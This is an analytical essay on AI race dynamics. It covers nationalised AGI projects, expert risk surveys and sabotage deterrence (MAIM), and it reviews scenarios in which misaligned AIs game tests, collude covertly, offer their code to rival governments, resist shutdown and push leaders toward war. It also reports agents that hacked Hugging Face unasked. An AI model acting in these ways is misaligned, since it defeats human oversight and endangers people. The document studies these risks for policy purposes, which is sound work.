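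If Amodei is right that AI already does much to speed up its own development, companies have more and more to lose by switching off a leading model. By the time a company sees worrying signs in a system like Agent-4, it may have few people left who can do the work without that system.

Since GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI has required its most advanced models to pass an alignment evaluation before its staff can use them internally. This could stop a model with obvious faults before anyone depends on it. Agent-4, the misaligned model in AI 2027, would be harder to stop because it recognises tests and is already doing most of the company's research when the safety team raises the alarm. Stopping it at that point would mean taking it away from the researchers. Under Anthropic's policy, for example, the company would decide for itself whether to do that if a careless rival were close behind.

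## How racing, malicious use and rogue AI are said to feed each other

A company that keeps using a misaligned system may still be able to switch it off, as long as the system has no power outside the company. The fifth premise is that rivalry gives the system that power. Several frameworks include the broader claim that racing, malicious use and rogue AI make one another more likely or more harmful. Because a framework isn't a story, each link needs its own argument, which makes the links easier to check.

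### The links between four sources of risk

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, name four sources of risk: malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. Organisational risks are accidents that happen because AI systems and the companies building them are complex and people make mistakes. The main links between the four sources, and to war and political power, are these:

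| Cause | What it makes worse | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Organisational failure, then malicious use | A company in a hurry spends less on information security, its model leaks, and someone who wants to do harm gets it |
| Race and poor organisational safety | Rogue AI | Researchers mistake general progress for progress in safety, so capabilities arrive sooner and leave less time to learn how to control them |
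| Military race | Damage from a rogue AI | Armed forces deploy more powerful and independent weapons, so losing control of them kills more people |
| Malicious use | Rogue AI | Someone deliberately gives an AI ambitious or destructive goals and little supervision |
| Malicious use | War | AI makes cyberattacks harder to trace, so the victim may retaliate against the wrong country |
| Fear of malicious use | Concentration of power | Governments increase surveillance and limit AI to a trusted few, who may then entrench themselves |

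Hendrycks and colleagues support several of these links only with hypothetical examples, but they give real cases for the claim that competition makes companies careless. Boeing rushed out an updated aircraft to compete with Airbus, with too little testing and pilot training, and two crashes killed 346 people. Ford planned to design and build the Pinto in only 25 months while imported cars were taking more of its market, and the car's fuel tank could explode in a rear collision. The 1984 gas leak in Bhopal fits less well, because the company that ran the plant had neglected maintenance and training as its profits fell, which a struggling company might do even without close rivals.

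All three cases ended in disaster, so they can't show how often competition leads to one. Grey and Segerie point out that drug companies also compete fiercely to reach the market first, but rarely race to the bottom on safety, because regulators must approve each drug and a harmful one can bring huge lawsuits. Strict enough rules can therefore keep competition from making an industry careless. The American and European rules on AI described earlier are far less strict than those for drugs.

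The link from malicious use to rogue AI has become more credible since 2023. A month after GPT-4 came out, someone used an open-source project to turn it into an agent called ChaosGPT and told it to "destroy humanity". It collected research on nuclear weapons and posted some tweets, but it couldn't plan far ahead or hack computers. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were very good at hacking, and nobody had asked them to attack the company.

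Much of the five-premise argument doesn't apply when someone creates a rogue AI deliberately. No developer has to overlook misalignment or vote to continue, and better alignment methods might not prevent it, because the AI has the harmful goal its user wanted. Racing can still contribute, since a rushed company may release a model too soon or fail to protect it from theft.

### Adding a risk and amplifying one

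A race can add a risk of its own or amplify one that exists anyway. One way to tell which is to suppose that every AI does exactly what its developers intended. If the race could still cause the disaster, it adds a risk; otherwise, it only amplifies the danger of misalignment.

Suppose a misaligned system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if its developer has no rivals, and a 20% chance if its developer is racing them. Suppose the race also creates an independent 5% chance of a catastrophic war. The total risk with a race is then 24%. Solving alignment would reduce it to 5%, and ending the race would reduce it to 10%. These reductions of 19 and 14 points add up to more than 24 because each includes the part of the risk that requires both misalignment and a race. So it makes little sense to ask what share of the risk comes from racing.

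Grey and Segerie argue that racing amplifies other AI risks. It spreads dangerous abilities before safeguards against misuse exist, leaves less time for alignment research and testing, and puts AI into essential systems before society can adapt. Their example of this early adoption is algorithmic trading, which firms took up for its speed before markets had adequate circuit breakers, contributing to sudden crashes.

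Hendrycks and colleagues count a race as a separate source of risk. In one of their stories, a false alarm starts a war between automated armies, and no rogue AI is involved. But in most of the links they draw from a race to the other sources, the race amplifies those sources.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) names three dangers for a country that races: it could be overtaken, it could end up in a war, or humanity could lose control of AI. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races and don't require misalignment. Racing increases the third danger by taking time and resources from safety research, encouraging secrecy and making it harder for rivals to work on safety together.

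Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list five dangers that racing makes worse:

- A misaligned AI takes over.
- A person or group uses an aligned AI to take over.
- A country starts a war to stop a rival from getting AGI.
- Rapid advances cause one disruption after another until society collapses.
- People gradually hand power to AIs that each do what they are told, until nobody can take it back.

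Solving alignment would remove only the first of these five dangers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call the dangers independent because each rests on substantially different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others. If each had a 5% chance, independently of the others, the chance of at least one occurring would be about 23%. If racing doubled each chance to 10%, the chance of at least one would rise to about 41%.

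The dangers may not be statistically independent, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge in a footnote. If a takeover by misaligned AI were unrealistic, misuse might become more likely, because someone could then control a very powerful system. Rendall and colleagues give what amounts to another example, in which officials who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a war over it but more likely to overlook a rogue AI. This kind of relationship can raise the overall risk. If the five dangers could never occur together, the chance of one of them happening would be 25% without racing and 50% with it, slightly more than if they were independent.

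### How racing amplifies misalignment

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give two reasons why racing makes misalignment more dangerous. The first uses a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which development is safe as long as a company's most capable system stays within the range the company knows how to handle. Tests can show that a new system is about to leave that range, but this helps only if the company can then slow down. A race makes slowing down harder, so it makes much safety research less useful, including tests for dangerous abilities and hidden goals.

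The second reason is that if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI before a more capable one replaces it. Better AI may also speed up technical safety research, but it can't speed up the negotiation of new laws and agreements between governments nearly as much.

Even these greater dangers may not stop anyone from racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the choice with a table of payoffs for two countries. Each gets 3 if neither races. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1 to reflect the dangers, but racing is still each country's better choice, whatever the other does. They set aside the possibility that extinction would be much worse than losing. If including it brought the payoff for a joint race below 0, a country whose rival raced would do better to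 hold back. Their case against racing depends partly on the claim that a country can influence whether its rival races.

### What 272 experts thought

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds.

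The study covered 24 risks, including "competitive dynamics", and experts rated the severity of only those in their own field. At most 68 people rated competitive dynamics. Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

Assuming no new safeguards, competitive dynamics tied for the highest severity score, 3.49 out of 5, with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. The experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%), compared with 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks.

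When experts were asked to assume that companies and governments took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions, the chance they gave for competitive dynamics fell to 7%. The chance for dangerous capabilities fell by about the same number of points, but only to 12%, and the chance for misalignment fell from about 17% to 9%. The figure for competitive dynamics may overstate how easy racing is to solve, because the main worry about a race is that it stops companies and governments from taking precautions. Saeri and colleagues also described the precautions only briefly, so experts may have imagined very different policies.

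The figures don't show how much danger a race adds. Saeri and colleagues define competitive dynamics to include a greater risk that developers will release unsafe systems. If a rushed developer released a misaligned system that killed two million people, an expert could count those deaths under competitive dynamics, misalignment or dangerous capabilities. Adding the percentages would count the same disaster more than once.

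The estimates may also be too high. People who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried about AI, and specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do. A catastrophe in this study can also be far smaller than the ones in the scenarios, such as a $100 billion loss, from which humanity would recover.

### Stolen and escaped copies

The frameworks give good reasons to think that rivalry makes misalignment more likely or harder to correct. The fifth premise requires the more specific claim that rivalry gives a misaligned system power. For example, a rival could steal the system.

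AI companies probably can't prevent such a theft. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five security levels, the highest of which would stop even a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. In 2025, experts generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3, and reaching level 4 or 5 would take more than a few months of quick fixes.

But the theft helps a misaligned system only if the thief has enough chips to run it, fails to notice the misalignment, and gives it important work. A government has good reason to distrust a model it stole from an enemy. Even in Veld's scenario, DeepCent eventually freezes its stolen copies of Agent-4, but too late.

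A system might also offer itself to another government. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that an AI could send its code and engineering instructions to governments with "little to lose and a lot to gain". Most would presumably suspect a trap, but one acceptance could be enough. If 30 governments each had an independent 5% chance of accepting, the chance of at least one acceptance would be about 79%. The most tempted governments might also have the fewest chips, which would limit what the system could do for them or for itself.

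Theft also weakens one motive for racing. If a rival can steal each new model, no country will stay far enough ahead to dominate the others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use this as an argument against racing. But the thefts would also make a misaligned system harder to shut down, because two hostile governments would have to agree to do it.

### AI in the armed forces

Armed forces could give a misaligned system weapons or make it essential to their planning. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this could happen even if commanders dislike the idea. In their account, AI makes combat too fast for people to keep up, and each side gives its systems more authority because it doesn't trust the other to hold back.

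They add that leaders might accept a 10% chance of losing control of superhuman AI weapons if the alternative were a 99% chance of losing a war. Those numbers make the choice look easier than it would probably be. If holding back raised the chance of defeat from 40% to 50%, for example, far fewer leaders would accept a 10% risk of extinction to avoid that increase.

There is some precedent for handing over such decisions. According to a 2014 leak, America's National Security Agency was developing MonsterMind, a program to detect and block cyberattacks automatically, which might later retaliate without human involvement. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system partly automated the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Neither involved a misaligned AI, so they are better evidence that a race could cause an accidental war than that it would give power to a system with its own goals.

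The main objection is that armed forces distrust systems they don't understand, especially when an enemy might manipulate those systems. Several nuclear powers have promised that humans will keep control of nuclear weapons, and Trump and Xi agreed in November that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such a rule, and think automation might appeal most to weaker states that were losing ground.

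A human can also take part in a decision without much control over it. If an officer must approve each strike but the AI chooses the targets, assesses the threat and drafts the plan, the officer may have little basis for refusing. Distrust of autonomous weapons is therefore only partial protection. Armed forces would also need people who could check the AI's advice without relying on the same AI.

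### Advisers that exaggerate the threat

In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 warns American generals about Chinese weapons, and its Chinese counterpart does the same in Beijing. For this to work, leaders must depend on their AI for information about the enemy and have no good way to check it.

A rival's AI capabilities could be difficult to check. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. They also compare the current talk of a race with China, much of which they say comes from the American technology industry, to past cases in which groups with privileged information and an interest in confrontation exaggerated a foreign threat. A misaligned AI adviser would have both the information and the interest. Research they cite found AI systems more persuasive than human experts, so it might also be more convincing. This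 suggests that leaders would be vulnerable if an AI tried to push two countries towards war, though none of it shows an AI doing so.

A government could protect itself by asking a rival company's model for a second opinion. This is more realistic than it is for the government in *AI 2027*, because several American companies are near the frontier. The second model would need access to the original intelligence, or it would only be judging the first model's summary. It might also have similar faults if the companies trained their models in similar ways. In Veld's scenario, even the aligned Elara-3, with full access to Agent-4's logs, can't prove its case to the human scientists.

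After a few years of military build-up, an honest AI adviser might give much the same warnings as a misaligned one, because the race itself would by then have created much of the danger.

### Deals between the AIs

The most speculative route in these scenarios is a bargain between misaligned AIs, such as the one that produces Consensus-1. The AIs would have to communicate without their owners noticing, recognise each other as misaligned, and trust each other to keep the deal. Each would also have to expect to gain more from the bargain than from exposing the other.

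The attack on Hugging Face shows that AI systems can cooperate in ways their developer didn't intend, but those agents were all trying to pass the same test, so they had little to bargain over. A deal between American and Chinese systems with different goals would be much harder to arrange.

One of the AIs might well expose the other's plot, since doing so could earn its owners' trust and remove a competitor. But it would also reveal that advanced AIs plot against people, and its owners might then investigate it more closely. Offering a reward might not help much, since the AI couldn't be sure that its owners wouldn't later retrain it or shut it down. Rendall and colleagues describe a similar problem between humans and AI, in which each might strike first out of fear of the other, even if both would rather cooperate.

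Two AIs would have the same difficulty trusting each other unless they could make their promises binding. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI might help countries do this. If so, the AIs could perhaps use the same methods. There is no evidence yet that they could, but a government that assumed they would always betray each other would be taking a large risk.

### Dependence without a conflict

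A misaligned system could also gain power without theft, weapons or secret deals. In another of Hendrycks and colleagues' stories, a system learns to look safe in tests, like the model in Cotra's account, and customers gradually give it more authority and supervise it less. Once so many people rely on it that shutting it down would be extremely disruptive, it starts to pursue its own goals and protects its hardware from being switched off.

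Competition leads companies to hand work over to AI faster, because a company that gives its AI more work can outperform one that doesn't. This route requires fewer unlikely events than the others and resembles the way companies already adopt software. It is also slower, so people have more time to notice a problem. It depends less on rivalry, since many people would rely on a helpful system just because it was convenient.

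### Whether it could kill everyone

It might be hard even for a system with weapons and wide influence to kill every human. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that extinction needs a separate argument, because people live all over the world in different conditions and some could adapt even to an unprecedented disaster. Evidence that AI could start a war or a pandemic is not enough. An account of extinction also has to explain why nobody stops the disaster while it is spreading, why no group survives it, and why any survivors can't recover.

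Unlike a virus or other natural disaster, a misaligned AI that wanted everyone dead could keep searching for survivors. It would need robots, power and factories that could run without human workers, and it would have to want extinction enough to make the effort. In *AI 2027*, the AIs acquire the robots and factories before the attack, through a military and industrial race that lasts more than a year. Without such a build-up, killing everyone would be much harder.

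The five-premise argument requires only a permanent loss of human power. Sienicki and Sienicki treat this as a separate outcome, which could happen gradually while people remained alive and even prosperous. They don't count giving an AI important decisions as such a loss if people can still replace the AI or change the arrangement. In their view, anyone who claims the loss is permanent has to show that no realistic way of regaining power remains.

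Countries could try to preserve their ability to shut AI down. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend keeping AI out of places where shutting it down would be extremely costly or impossible, such as critical infrastructure. They also propose an international "off-switch" that would let governments deactivate AI systems around the world. The switch would require rivals to cooperate, but a country could act alone to keep its power grid and hospitals able to run without AI. It would then have higher costs than a competitor that didn't.

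## Nationalised and merged AGI projects

If competition keeps developers from slowing down, a government could reduce the number of competitors by merging its country's AI projects or taking them over, then use the longer lead to proceed more cautiously. The President does something like this in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* and in the 2026 scenario. Critics argue that a merger would provoke China and give too few people too much power.

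### Four forms of state control

"Nationalisation" can mean several arrangements, which differ in who owns the models, who makes decisions, and whether other companies can keep building their own.

Under *government oversight*, a company keeps its models and datacentres, but officials can see what it is doing and may have a say in its decisions. Its rivals carry on as before. OpenBrain's Oversight Committee is a strong version of this arrangement.

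In a *forced merger of computing power*, the government makes trailing companies sell or hand over their datacentres to one project. That project can stay privately owned, but the trailing companies can no longer train frontier models.

A *public-private consortium* is a joint project in which companies keep a stake or a seat in the management and share control with officials.

Under *full state ownership*, the government owns the models and datacentres and appoints the people who run them, though private firms may still work for it as contractors.

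In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, China merges its AI projects in stages. It begins in mid-2026 by making its AI companies share information. Over the next year, its best researchers join a DeepCent-led collective with a huge new datacentre at a nuclear power plant. The United States moves more slowly. In February 2027, the President receives a memo with options ranging from business as usual to full nationalisation. Industry leaders tell him that nationalising OpenBrain would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", and he settles for stricter security.

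### The Defense Production Act

Both scenarios rely on the Defense Production Act, an American law from 1950. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) explains in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the Act lets the President make companies accept contracts required for national defence, and control the distribution of materials, services and facilities essential to it. The government might therefore give one project so many chips that nobody else could train a frontier model. This would in effect ban rival projects without changing who owns the companies. A literal reading of the Act seems to allow this, but people disagree about whether it would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

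*AI 2027* mostly avoids this problem. In August 2027 the White House plans to use the Act if America's lead is in danger, and a footnote warns that resistance from the companies' chief executives would make this a political and legal nightmare. By the time the President uses it in November, the executives have agreed to cooperate, because they want to keep some of their power and trust OpenBrain's safety record less than OpenBrain does. They accept token payments for their computing power without suing, and they and much of their staff join OpenBrain. A real company with a strong model might well go to court. Even a short delay would have mattered in the story, because DeepCent catches up in December.

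### The mergers in the two scenarios

The November merger closes the AGI projects of five trailing companies and raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. DeepCent has 10%, so OpenBrain's advantage grows from two to one to five to one. (America has about 70% in total, but the rest is in small clusters, in critical use, or otherwise hard to bring in.)

Giving up Agent-4 slows OpenBrain's research by a factor of 3.5, and the extra computing power makes up for only part of that slowdown. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, 2.5 times as much computing power makes research about 1.6 times as fast. This is consistent with OpenBrain losing its lead for a while despite the merger.

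Five to ten technology executives and a similar number of officials, including the President, then run the project together. The full committee must approve any change to the AI's written specification. All members can read the logs of one another's conversations with the models, so nobody can secretly use a superintelligence to plot against the rest. A few fantasise about taking over the world, but are held back partly because the new models reason in readable English, which makes secret loyalties harder to hide. If the project returned to neuralese to go faster, it would weaken its protection against both secret loyalties and misalignment.

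*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* has two mergers. NeuroMorph and Elaris discuss merging to reach superintelligence before OpenBrain, and they decide to do it because of the leaked memo about Agent-4. NeuroMorph's shareholders receive 40% of the combined company. In November, with Agent-4 shut down and China in the lead, the President decides to pool America's computing power in one company. Elara-3 looks increasingly trustworthy, while tests suggest that OpenBrain's older Agent-3 may also be misaligned. He uses the Act to sell most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris, which devotes 20% of its total to alignment and control, up from a previous high of 9% at any company in the story.

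Giving the chips to the company with the safer model makes more sense than giving them to whichever company is ahead. But the government has to know which model is safer, and human scientists had found the tests ambiguous only weeks earlier. If the President had chosen wrongly, he would have given a misaligned system most of the country's computing power and let its developer absorb the competitor best able to expose it.

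### Aschenbrenner's case for a government project

The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness*, an essay from June 2024, that the US government would and should take charge of building superintelligence. He expected some form of government project by 2027 or 2028.

His prediction depends on the military value of superintelligence, which he wrote would give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman, *The Manhattan Trap*, 2024). He thought that once officials believed this, they would not leave the technology to a start-up. The companies might agree to a joint venture, with a relationship to the state like that of a large defence contractor. He did not expect the government to seize them outright.

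He wanted this partly because he thought start-ups could not protect their secrets from Chinese intelligence. He also argued that a president is subject to elections, courts and a constitution, whereas a chief executive in command of superintelligence would answer to hardly anyone. Finally, he expected a comfortable lead over China to leave time to get safety right. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes him calling the main alternative, an international treaty on safety, "fanciful".

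In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from Forethought, disputes that a single project is inevitable. Rising costs will probably reduce the number of projects, but two can both pay for themselves if revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it. Competition law also discourages monopolies, and the government could get much of what it wants through contracts with several companies. These are good reasons for doubt, though a frightened government could override most of them.

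### Whether fewer companies would race less

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) provides theoretical support for merging AGI projects. In its model, companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more companies, more of the total goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe if it arrives.

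A simple example shows why this might happen. Suppose a company's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total speed. If it has no rivals, going faster doesn't change its chance of winning. With one equal rival, going 1% faster raises that chance by about 0.5% in relative terms, and with four equal rivals, by about 0.8%.

The effect is much larger in Gan's model. In a race between two companies, each spends 11% of its computing power on capability. With three companies the share is 50% (the share Gan assumed to begin with), and with four or five it is 95%, the most the model allows. By those figures, merging three American companies that face one Chinese rival would reduce the number of racers from four to two and the share spent on capability from 95% to 11%. But all the companies in the model are identical, and no government reacts to the merger.

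Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a certain number of companies, each keeps racing even though it expects AGI to do more harm than good, because the others will continue anyway and a catastrophe would hurt it whether or not it took part. Below that number, giving each company more resources can make AGI safer, because the company can pursue both speed and safety. Dziuda therefore suggests both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A public project that put safety first could also make private companies more careful, so a government might get some of the benefits of a merger without merging any companies.

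Forethought expects merging to help less. Teams inside one project might still compete, and regulation could restrain several companies without combining them. Separate companies also have reasons to scrutinise one another's systems and publish safety research. In the 2026 scenario, only a competitor's model is capable enough to test Agent-4 properly.

### How China might respond

A merger that speeds up American research could reduce racing with China, because a longer lead would give the US more time to pause later. Forethought gives several reasons this might not happen. China might merge its own projects, perhaps more efficiently, or blockade Taiwan. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas might slow the American project. And if the government had justified the project as a way to beat China, its leaders might find it harder to pause, even with a longer lead.

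This last objection seems the most serious. Merging is meant to give the people in charge more time, but the mission that comes with it discourages them from using that time.

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions behind Aschenbrenner's project but argue that they count against it. If superintelligence would give one country a decisive military advantage, and other governments know this, an American project threatens their survival. If China can steal the results, America loses its lead, and if it can't, China has a reason to attack before the project is finished. In *AI 2027*, China responds to the merger by seeking a mutual slowdown and considering war if it doesn't get one.

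If the same assumption is true, losing control is more likely. An advantage would probably be decisive only if AI improved too fast for other countries to catch up or intervene, and such rapid progress would leave the least time to develop ways to control the AI.

Katzke and Futerman therefore think the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. They illustrate it with payoffs of 10 each if neither country races and 1 each if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If p is the chance that the other country holds back, the expected payoff is 10p for holding back and 2p + (1 − p) for racing, so a country should hold back if p is above one-ninth, or about 11%.

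Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoffs make racing the better choice whatever the other country does, because they rank racing alone above mutual restraint. The two examples differ mainly in how good they assume winning would be. A government that expects to win safely will value racing alone more highly than one that expects a war or a rogue AI. Even a worried government might go ahead if it distrusted its rival. Katzke and Futerman give the example of a country that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its AI, but a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if it holds back. They therefore want inspections and other checks that would let each side confirm the other's restraint.

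### Security, secrecy and power

Better security is one of the stronger arguments for state involvement. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by RAND, an American research organisation, that without government help, companies may be unable to stop foreign governments from stealing their models. A single project would also have fewer security systems that could fail. But it would be a more valuable target, and Forethought sees no reason in principle why the government couldn't protect several companies. Forethought thinks centralising might do more to stop weaker thieves, such as terrorists, than to stop China.

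Tight security tends to mean secrecy. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo predicts that a few dozen people would be responsible for judging whether the latest AIs were trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of those people's worries to take seriously. The White House would hesitate to bring in outside experts because each one might leak. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a misaligned system that this group believes is aligned.

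Kokotajlo once thought openness would make the race worse. He changed his mind because he now expects rivals to race about as hard as they can anyway, and he expects China to find out what is happening even if the American public doesn't. The Soviet Union found out about the Manhattan Project even though it was kept secret from Congress. Kokotajlo wants companies to publish their models' abilities and their safety arguments, and to give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models they use internally. He estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the systems.

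A private company could be just as secretive, so this argument counts against hidden projects more than merged ones. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether the government should centralise AI, proposes safeguards for a state project. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to block the training of new models. Both technical staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and employees could raise objections anonymously through a representative.

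Forethought asks what would stop a project from ignoring such checks once it had enormous power. It is very unsure, but thinks merging is probably harmful overall, mainly because it makes a coup or a permanent dictatorship more likely. Katzke and Futerman similarly argue that whoever controls an AI that can defeat foreign armies could also use it against their own country's institutions. This weakens Aschenbrenner's appeal to the constitution, which restrains presidents only as long as other people have the power to enforce it.

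Forethought's judgement depends partly on its authors' estimate that the chance of catastrophe from misalignment is below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's. Someone who puts the risk at 50% might accept a greater danger of dictatorship to slow the race, but only if they believed that merging the projects would slow it.

### The Manhattan Project after Germany failed

The Manhattan Project is a useful test of whether a state project slows down when its rival drops out. America built the atomic bomb largely out of fear that Germany would build one first. In November 1944 the Alsos mission, an American intelligence team, found papers in Strasbourg showing that the Germans were far from having a bomb. The project continued at full speed. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left soon afterwards, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States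 tested its first bomb in July.

The original reason for the race was gone, but the project had acquired other purposes. America was still at war with Japan, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. This is an imperfect test because the bomb still had a military use.

The Manhattan Project is also weak evidence about how cautious a state AI project would be. Some of its physicists had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they did the calculations and concluded that it would not. More time would not have made the bomb much less dangerous to its makers, whereas it could help the makers of a misaligned AI a great deal. Still, the case suggests that the leaders of a state project may not treat a longer lead as a reason to slow down. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes fixed checkpoints at which the project must show that it is safe before continuing,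 which would give its leaders less freedom to find a new reason to hurry.

### How far governments had moved by late 2026

By late 2026 the United States had moved only towards government oversight, the lightest form. It tested models and could ask for a delay, as it did with GPT-5.6, but September's voluntary accord gave officials no vote in a company's decisions. Officials have more power than this on OpenBrain's committee, even before the merger.

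American competition law may also hinder voluntary cooperation. Gan notes that even the accord's regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns. A merger between two leading companies, like the one between NeuroMorph and Elaris, would presumably raise much greater concerns.

China had not visibly started the nationalisation that *AI 2027* dates to mid-2026. A secret project remains possible, but a large one would be hard to hide because it would need chips and researchers that dozens of competing companies are using.

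## Threats to sabotage rival projects

A government that merges its country's AI projects still can't order competitors abroad to stop. It could instead threaten to sabotage their projects, and they could threaten to sabotage its own. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a system of deterrence based on such threats, called *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM. Any state that tried to dominate the others through AI could expect them to sabotage its project before it succeeded.

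### Why a state would attack

If only one country had superintelligence, it might be able to disable its rivals' nuclear weapons, and the rivals could not rely on its promise not to. If the country lost control of the system, they would be in danger anyway. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that rivals have a reason to stop such a project whether or not its AI is aligned.

One proposed ladder of responses begins with spying on rival AI projects, which governments already do. The next step is covert sabotage that spoils training runs, followed by open cyberattacks, physical attacks on datacentres and power supplies, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the milder steps gives the other side a chance to back down.

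*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that AI projects are easy targets. Datacentres are too big and give off too much heat to hide underground easily, security at most companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

The 2025 paper holds that MAIM already describes the position of the AI powers. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an article proposing the same idea, predicts more cautiously that MAIM will become the default as governments recognise the danger. This prediction fits events better than the paper's claim. In early 2026, Mazarr wrote in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, that neither country seemed to be thinking this way. In September, Trump treated America's large lead as a reason not to slow down, whereas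 under MAIM it should have made him worry about an attack.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

The name MAIM echoes MAD, or mutual assured destruction, in which neither side launches nuclear weapons because the other would survive long enough to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven features that make MAD work and find that MAIM lacks most of them. MAIM's defenders answer each point, some more convincingly than others.

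| Nuclear deterrence | Wildeford and Delaney's objection to MAIM | Defenders' answer |
|---|---|---|
| A launch is an unmistakable trigger | AI improves gradually, so no single step clearly justifies an attack | Fully automated AI research could be the trigger |
| The victim sees missiles coming | Rivals may hide or scatter their projects | Inspections can supplement spying |
| The victim knows who attacked | AI could help an attacker pose as someone else | Sabotage deters even if nobody knows who did it |
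| The victim can still retaliate after a first strike | This is unclear for AI | MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation |
| Retaliation almost certainly succeeds | The victim can rebuild datacentres or move training elsewhere | Protecting a project takes time and money away from the race |
| The weapons don't launch themselves | An AI may escape human control | This gives rivals another reason to intervene |
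| Both sides understand the situation | Few governments think in these terms yet | MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930 |

Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM is a threat to act first, which they compare to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and that critics wrongly judge it as a form of retaliation. This deals with the objections about attribution and surviving a first strike, but it raises a worse one. Mazarr points out that the nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to strike first. He and two RAND colleagues had earlier warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

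### When to attack, wait or race harder

A simple example shows what the threat depends on. Suppose China thinks an American project has a probability q of leading to American domination. China values keeping the present balance of power at 100, being dominated at 0, and a major war at −100. It has three options:

- **Wait.** The expected value is 100(1 − q).
- **Attack.** There is a 10% risk of war. Otherwise, the attack has a probability s of ending the danger, and if it fails, China is no worse off than if it had waited. The expected value is −10 + 90(1 − q(1 − s)).
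- **Race harder.** This halves the chance of American domination but adds a 10% risk that China loses control of its own AI, which it considers as bad as a war. The expected value is −10 + 90(1 − q/2).

| Situation | Wait | Attack | Race harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 20%, s = 60% | **80** | 73 | 71 |
| q = 50%, s = 60% | 50 | **62** | 58 |
| q = 50%, s = 30% | 50 | 49 | **58** |
| q = 50%, s = 60%, but a 30% risk of war | 50 | 26 | **58** |

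China attacks only in the second case. If sabotage is unreliable or likely to start a war, the same fear makes China race harder, which is the opposite of what MAIM's supporters want.

For the threat to slow a race, rivals must be able to see progress in time and know roughly what would trigger an attack. Sabotage must cause a lasting delay without setting off a wider war. The country under threat must also be better off holding back than going ahead and risking an attack.

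### Seeing the danger in time

Jason Ross Arnold doubts that either country could watch the other well enough. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he argues that chips and datacentres are an unreliable guide to progress because a better algorithm can matter just as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 partly for this reason. The United States might also see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and attack by mistake. Spying adds to the tension because a country that finds spies in its AI companies can't easily tell whether they came to monitor its progress or steal its models.

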